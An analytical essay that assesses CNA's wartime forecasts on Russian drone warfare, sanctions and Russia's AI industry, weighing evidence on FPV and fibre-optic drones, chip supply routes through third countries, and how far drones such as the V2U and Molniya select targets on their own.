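In 2022 some Russian soldiers compared themselves to "blind kittens" because they could not see what was happening a few kilometres away. Volunteers raised money on the messaging service Telegram and bought DJI Mavic drones abroad, since the company had stopped selling in Russia and Ukraine. Some of the volunteers claimed that inexperienced operators lost one in three drones on the first or second flight. In early September about 300 operators and enthusiasts met in Nizhny Novgorod for "Dronnitsa", several days of classes meant to train more instructors. Later that month the Defence Ministry told newly mobilised soldiers that they could bring their own quadcopters to the front.

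Edmonds and Bendett describe an argument over the Dobrynya, a quadcopter from the state arms company Almaz-Antey. Critics recognised its frame as that of a Chinese racing drone. The company replied that it was catching up and could not ignore its competitors' experience, and it admitted that the camera and transmitters were imported. The Russian think tank CAST defended the copying and said the army needed thousands of such drones a month.

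Racing drones converted into FPV attack drones became more important weapons than the Mavic. Ukraine used them successfully in late 2022 and early 2023, and Russia began copying it. By the end of Ukraine's 2023 summer offensive, according to Kofman, FPV drones were stopping most daytime movement within five to 10 kilometres of the front. Ukrainian troops had to resupply at night and advance on foot in small groups. The program did not mention FPV drones in its reflection, but they spread the same way it had described the Mavic spreading. Soldiers and volunteers adapted civilian technology before the state took over mass production.

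By June 2025 Ukraine's foreign intelligence service estimated that Russia was producing two million small drones a year. Katola (2026), in *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours*, reported that Russia had used more than 10,000 kamikaze drones on one October day. Nearly all of these must have been small front-line drones, since Owl Insight counted at most 707 long-range drones in any single November attack.

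Russia began steering many FPV drones through a fibre-optic cable to get round jamming. The drone unwinds the cable as it flies. Longer cables weigh more, so the longest flights need bigger drones. In June 2025 Beskrestnov publicised footage of a Chinese-made coil that held 50 kilometres of cable and weighed 3.8 kilograms, more than a standard light FPV drone can lift. According to Zvenyhorodskyi's *In Russia's Long Drone Shadow* (2026), fibre-optic drones and higher production helped Russia gain ground along parts of the front.

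### Drone units and training

Before the war, a Russian brigade typically had one drone company. In 2023 some brigades formed assault battalions with their own drone platoons. Each platoon had 12 soldiers, including a reconnaissance team and an FPV squad. Brigade drone companies also added FPV squads. Volunteer formations such as the Sudoplatov battalion had more freedom to experiment. Russia then began planning drone regiments of four battalions each. The Rubicon Centre, which hunts Ukrainian drone crews, is part of the same move towards specialised units.

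Edmonds and Bendett had been more specific about this than the program. In March 2023 they told NATO to expect small Russian drones constantly over the battlefield and platoons and companies that could increasingly scout and attack on their own. The new assault battalions fit that forecast well.

There is less evidence on training. In leaflets from 2022, volunteers told pilots not to launch twice from the same place and to warn friendly jamming units before a flight. State media soon showed mobilised soldiers learning to fly quadcopters, but Edmonds and Bendett could not tell how many received this training. The army later issued an FPV guide that listed tasks such as correcting artillery fire, laying mines and intercepting other drones. The guide is evidence that the army had made FPV drones part of its official practice, but not of how well the average operator could fly one.

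## Sanctions and Russia's work on AI and autonomous weapons

The effect of sanctions on Russian technology is the only wartime subject on which Fink published under her own name. She, Gorenburg, Bendett and Edmonds wrote *A Technological Divorce*, a nine-page paper that CNA released on 5 April 2022. They predicted long-term damage to Russia's technology sector, particularly its AI industry. That industry has since fallen further behind, but Russia has kept getting the chips its drones need, and some of those drones can now finish an attack after losing contact with their operators.

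### The argument of *A Technological Divorce*

The four authors described the sector as already weak before the war. The government funded most of it, private companies took little initiative, and young specialists were leaving the country. Vladimir Putin's government had tried to help by loosening the rules for testing new technology, expanding technical education and offering young experts reasons to stay. Even so, the authors were unsure whether Russia could compete.

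The invasion then cut off much of Russia's chip supply. The United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea imposed sanctions, and most large multinational companies pulled out of their Russian projects to protect their reputations. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms, stopped making Russian-designed processors. This undermined import substitution, Russia's policy of replacing foreign parts and software with domestic ones, because processors designed in Russia still had to be made abroad. Chinese manufacturers could not replace TSMC. About 70 percent of Russia's semiconductors came from China, but they were mostly less advanced types.

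The paper estimated that Russia had enough processors for one to two years, but enough memory and disks for only three to four months. On those figures, memory would have run short by late summer 2022 and processors between spring 2023 and spring 2024. Meanwhile, foreign partners were ending joint research and specialists were emigrating, and state aid would not make up for the loss.

The forecast of lasting harm is the authors' own judgement. The figures for stock levels almost certainly originated with Russian companies or the Russian press, because analysts working from published sources could not inspect Russian warehouses. Companies that wanted state support had a reason to exaggerate their shortages, while officials had a reason to play them down.

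Bendett was more cautious about weapons. In a Defense One article that month (2022), he wrote only that military AI research "may be affected" by the loss of imported chips.

Fink gave a podcast interview on sanctions in July 2022. No transcript has been found, and CNA describes the episode in a single sentence, so she cannot be quoted from it on drones or chips.

### The "bleak" outlook of September 2022

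By September 2022, analysts in CNA's Russia program were gloomier. In an unsigned reflection that month, they called the outlook for Russian progress in AI and autonomy "bleak". Samsung and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had ended their partnerships. The Chinese company Huawei had cut back its research in Russia because it feared secondary sanctions, which punish outsiders for dealing with a sanctioned country. Tax breaks and cheap mortgages had not kept IT workers in Russia. The government and the industry were considering reviving a Soviet rule that made state-funded graduates work for assigned organisations for three years. The analysts still expected Chinese products to fill some of the gaps, and thought Russian AI companies might eventually find partners in China.

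Their finding that Russia showed no sign of using AI in the fighting rested on open sources, which can rule out some uses better than others. If Russia had been using large numbers of drones that kept following their targets under jamming, Ukrainian soldiers would probably have noticed and recovered the computers from the wrecks, and Russian manufacturers, who liked to advertise AI, would probably have publicized it. The lack of evidence was therefore a fairly good sign that such drones were rare. Later research supports this. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a study for the Institute for the Study of War, Stepanenko (2025) dates Russia's first use of drones with automatic image recognition to mid or late 2023.

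However, software that sorts drone footage or intercepted radio traffic at a headquarters leaves no wreckage. CNA's analysts had little chance of detecting it, so their search could not rule out that Russia was using it.

In August 2022 the Defence Ministry announced a department for putting AI into weapons, which was meant to coordinate research scattered across the ministry, its institutes and the arms companies. CNA's analysts thought the department "may be central" to policy and to the actual work, but there is little public evidence of what it has achieved. Much of the later progress with drones came from commercial companies and volunteers. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, the ministry's Soviet-era research institutes are good at missiles and jammers but lack the people and methods for modern software.

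The military has data that outside developers need. In 2025 it began systematically collecting drone video, flight data and strike results, partly to train AI models. Putin has also moved control of AI further up the hierarchy. In February 2026 he created a presidential commission on AI whose members include the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the domestic security service.

### What happened to the AI industry

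The two CNA papers were largely right about the civilian industry. In March, Fortune (2022) reported that 50,000 to 70,000 IT workers had already left Russia. Russia's digital minister put the total for 2022 at about 100,000, according to DFRLab's *Russia's digital tech isolationism* (2024). The government exempted IT workers from conscription to keep the rest.

Russia was also losing the United States, a larger partner in AI research than China. In 2021, Russian researchers had written 911 AI papers with American colleagues and 304 with Chinese ones, according to Fortune.

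The forecasts about chips had more mixed results. Epifanova (2023), in *Tech Sanctions Against Russia* for the German Council on Foreign Relations, found that Russia could no longer get high-end chips through normal trade, but that loopholes and unofficial imports weakened the sanctions. She concluded that Russia had scaled back its technological goals and become more dependent on third countries than ever.

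The shortage of computing power persisted. RFE/RL (2025), the US-funded broadcaster, expected Russian AI to develop slowly while sanctions lasted. In July 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, described Russia as largely absent from the AI boom and blamed the war, sanctions and emigration for widening the gap. The effect of sanctions alone is hard to isolate, since specialists had been leaving before the war and many who left in 2022 were fleeing the war itself.

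The Russian government has adjusted its aims for AI. According to Bondar's CSIS report *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), Russia's AI strategy, updated in February 2024, names the United States and China as the leaders and does not present Russia as a rival in the most advanced research. Russian developers instead adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, including Llama from the United States, Mistral from France, and Qwen and DeepSeek from China.

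Gateway House, an Indian think tank, takes a much more favourable view, arguing that Russia has built a working "sovereign" AI industry despite sanctions. It maps more than three dozen AI companies with Russian operations or origins. That list is evidence that the industry did not collapse, but the CNA researchers had predicted lasting harm rather than collapse. The claim that the industry is "sovereign" is harder to defend, because even the most technically capable private institutions in Russia now build their AI on Chinese foundations, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*.

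### How drone makers kept getting parts

The Special Technology Centre in St Petersburg, which makes the Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone, kept obtaining Western electronics despite being under American sanctions since 2016. In *The Orlan Complex*, a RUSI investigation with Reuters and the Russian news site iStories, Byrne, Watling and colleagues (2022) found no sign that the Centre imported foreign parts directly. SMT-iLogic, a company that some of the Centre's shareholders had helped to found, imported them, and the Centre paid it tens of millions of dollars.

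Between October 2020 and February 2022, a Florida company owned by Igor Kazhdan, a Russian-American citizen, supplied more than 1,300 small computer modules to SMT-iLogic and another St Petersburg firm. Investigators had found the same model of module inside an Orlan-10. US prosecutors accused Kazhdan of illegally exporting controlled goods.

After the invasion, the two St Petersburg firms changed suppliers, and their imports rose sharply from May 2022. Several Hong Kong companies became SMT-iLogic's main sources. The trade was therefore already recovering when CNA's analysts wrote in September that sanctions would have a lasting effect on Russia's ability to build such weapons. The analysts did not have the RUSI findings, which came out in December.

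Bondar's 2026 study covers many more drones. She started with a Ukrainian military intelligence database of more than 5,350 electronic components recovered from Russian weapons. She kept only the drone parts that could support AI, a total of 705, made up of 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Companies headquartered in the United States made about 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory units and 38 percent of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of the 705 parts.

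These shares describe who made the parts, but Russia can buy an American company's chip from a dealer in Hong Kong. Bondar finds that China has become the main channel for the chips and microelectronics Russia needs, as direct Western exports have fallen. The April 2022 paper may well have been right about Chinese manufacturers, but Russia's drone makers could get chips in China that were made elsewhere.

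The count also doesn't measure how many drones were autonomous. Bondar included every processor that could in theory run AI software, so some of the 465 may never have run any. She says that finding such a component in a drone does not prove the drone was autonomous.

Sanctions could hold back a national AI industry without stopping this trade because the two need very different hardware. Training a large language model takes a data centre with thousands of powerful processors, and it is difficult to buy and maintain that much restricted equipment in secret. A drone needs only one small computer, which must be so light and use so little power that designers couldn't fit the most advanced chips on board even if they could buy them. Many suitable chips are also used in civilian products, and small traders can ship them in modest batches through several countries. The software is even easier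 to get, because developers can take a free image-recognition model, train it once on pictures of military vehicles and copy it to every drone.

Sanctions may still have raised prices and delayed deliveries, which a count of recovered parts cannot reveal.

### Navigation and the final approach

Many drones that manufacturers advertise as having AI still attack only what a person has chosen. Navigation software helps a drone find its way without satellite signals, for instance by comparing the ground below with a stored map. Final-approach software keeps the drone on course for a target its operator has picked, even if jamming cuts the link between them. A drone chooses targets independently only if it searches for something to attack and decides what to hit. Even then, people decide where to send it and what to train it to recognise.

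In June 2025 Stepanenko judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine was yet using AI drones at scale. Both countries had worked on image recognition since at least 2023, with uneven results. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away. Both armies had turned to fibre-optic drones, which were simpler and available sooner.

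Russian developers had just announced mass production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone. They claimed that it navigated by stored maps and image recognition and could strike without further help once an operator had chosen the target.

The Lancet also has software for the last part of its flight. One operator said in an interview that he could switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job". Bondar traced the name to IRRA, software that the manufacturer, Zala, installs on civilian drones to inspect pipelines and look for fires. She thinks the two are the same system, though her evidence is mostly the similar names. After Zala publicised a Lancet strike on a fast Ukrainian sea drone, Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path looked more like that of a drone under human control.

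The Molniya, a cheap winged attack drone that volunteers first built from foam and plywood in garages, has much simpler software. The operator locks on to a target, and the drone follows a moving shape that stands out from its background but can't distinguish a tank from a truck. The first version reportedly cost about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets in September 2025, according to figures Bondar cites.

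Bondar writes that every mass-produced Molniya now has basic AI functions, which seems to contradict what Stepanenko concluded only three months before that September. The two accounts differ partly because Stepanenko did not count a drone as fully AI-enabled if a person still had to identify the target, whereas Bondar includes simple tracking among AI functions. The software may also have spread quickly, but Bondar's account of the Molniya relies partly on Russian press reports.

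Russia is using similar guidance in defence, to help an interceptor approach its target. In August 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025) cited a Russian military blogger's account of the Yolka, an interceptor that steers itself into another drone after launch and destroys it by collision.

### The V2U and independent choice of targets

The best evidence of a Russian drone choosing its own targets concerns the V2U, a small winged drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms. It carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a compact computer for running neural networks, and reportedly uses YOLOv5, a freely available model that finds objects in images. Stepanenko, citing a Ukrainian expert's account from May 2025, describes what appears to be the same drone. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in small test groups, and no operator had to approve the final strike.

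Bondar judges the V2U is probably fully autonomous. The drones Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile phone networks. Those intercepted in October and November had no communication equipment, so nobody could have steered them or approved a strike after launch.

The missing modem shows that no one chose the target during the flight, but a drone with no radio could also be flying to preset coordinates. The argument that the V2U selects targets therefore depends on its software and on reports of its behavior. In one reported attack in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. Bondar treats this as evidence that the group of drones made its own decision. Yet V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so a distant operator could have redirected the seven. The later drones,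 which have no modems, are stronger evidence that the V2U selects targets, but it is unclear how often they pick the right one.

The evidence that V2Us cooperate as a swarm is weaker. Bondar suggests that each drone uses its camera to recognise the others by the distinctive coloured markings on their wings, but she acknowledges that this is an inference. The company Kronshtadt had been promoting a more ambitious idea since 2021, in which one large uncrewed aircraft would direct up to 10 small drones. Bondar found no evidence that Russia had fielded it, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

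The evidence about the Shahed is weaker. Ukraine has recovered a Jetson Orin computer from one. This makes the Ukrainian adviser's remark about jammed drones choosing targets over Kyiv plausible, but the computer could equally be there to help with navigation.

Even the V2U would probably not count as "intellectualized" by Burenok's standard, which Fink reviewed in 2021. It may make decisions under uncertainty, but there is no sign that it teaches itself or rewrites its own software.

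### CNA's 2025 view of Russian innovation

In August 2025, after Fink had left CNA, its analysts Petersen, Schwartz and Rosa-Hernandez (2025) published a study of what the Russian military had learned from the war. They found that drones had greatly changed Russian tactics but that ideas about how to fight a major war had hardly changed. Russian military writers blamed poor planning and unexpected Western support for Ukraine, and maintained that their concepts had been right. The writers looked to AI, better drones and new tactics for solutions. Petersen and colleagues called this a mixture of "confirmation bias and technological fetishism".

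Bondar gives a more favourable picture of Russian adaptation than Petersen and colleagues do. She followed more than 150 Telegram channels, many of them used by engineers and volunteers, and interviewed Ukrainian soldiers, while Petersen and colleagues relied mainly on military journals. Both accounts can be right, because a volunteer group can redesign a drone in a few months while generals go on planning for the same kind of war. The journals may also make Russian thinking look more rigid than it is, since an officer has good reason not to attack official doctrine in print during a war.

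In 2025 Russia formally established its Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drone warfare, and it reportedly plans to open an academy for them, possibly as early as 2027. But according to Petersen and colleagues, Russian commanders still want to restore fast attacks by tanks and infantry, partly by suppressing the enemy's reconnaissance and long-range weapons. Petersen and colleagues warned that in five years an army much like the one of 2025 might still succeed in a more limited war, for example in the Baltic region.
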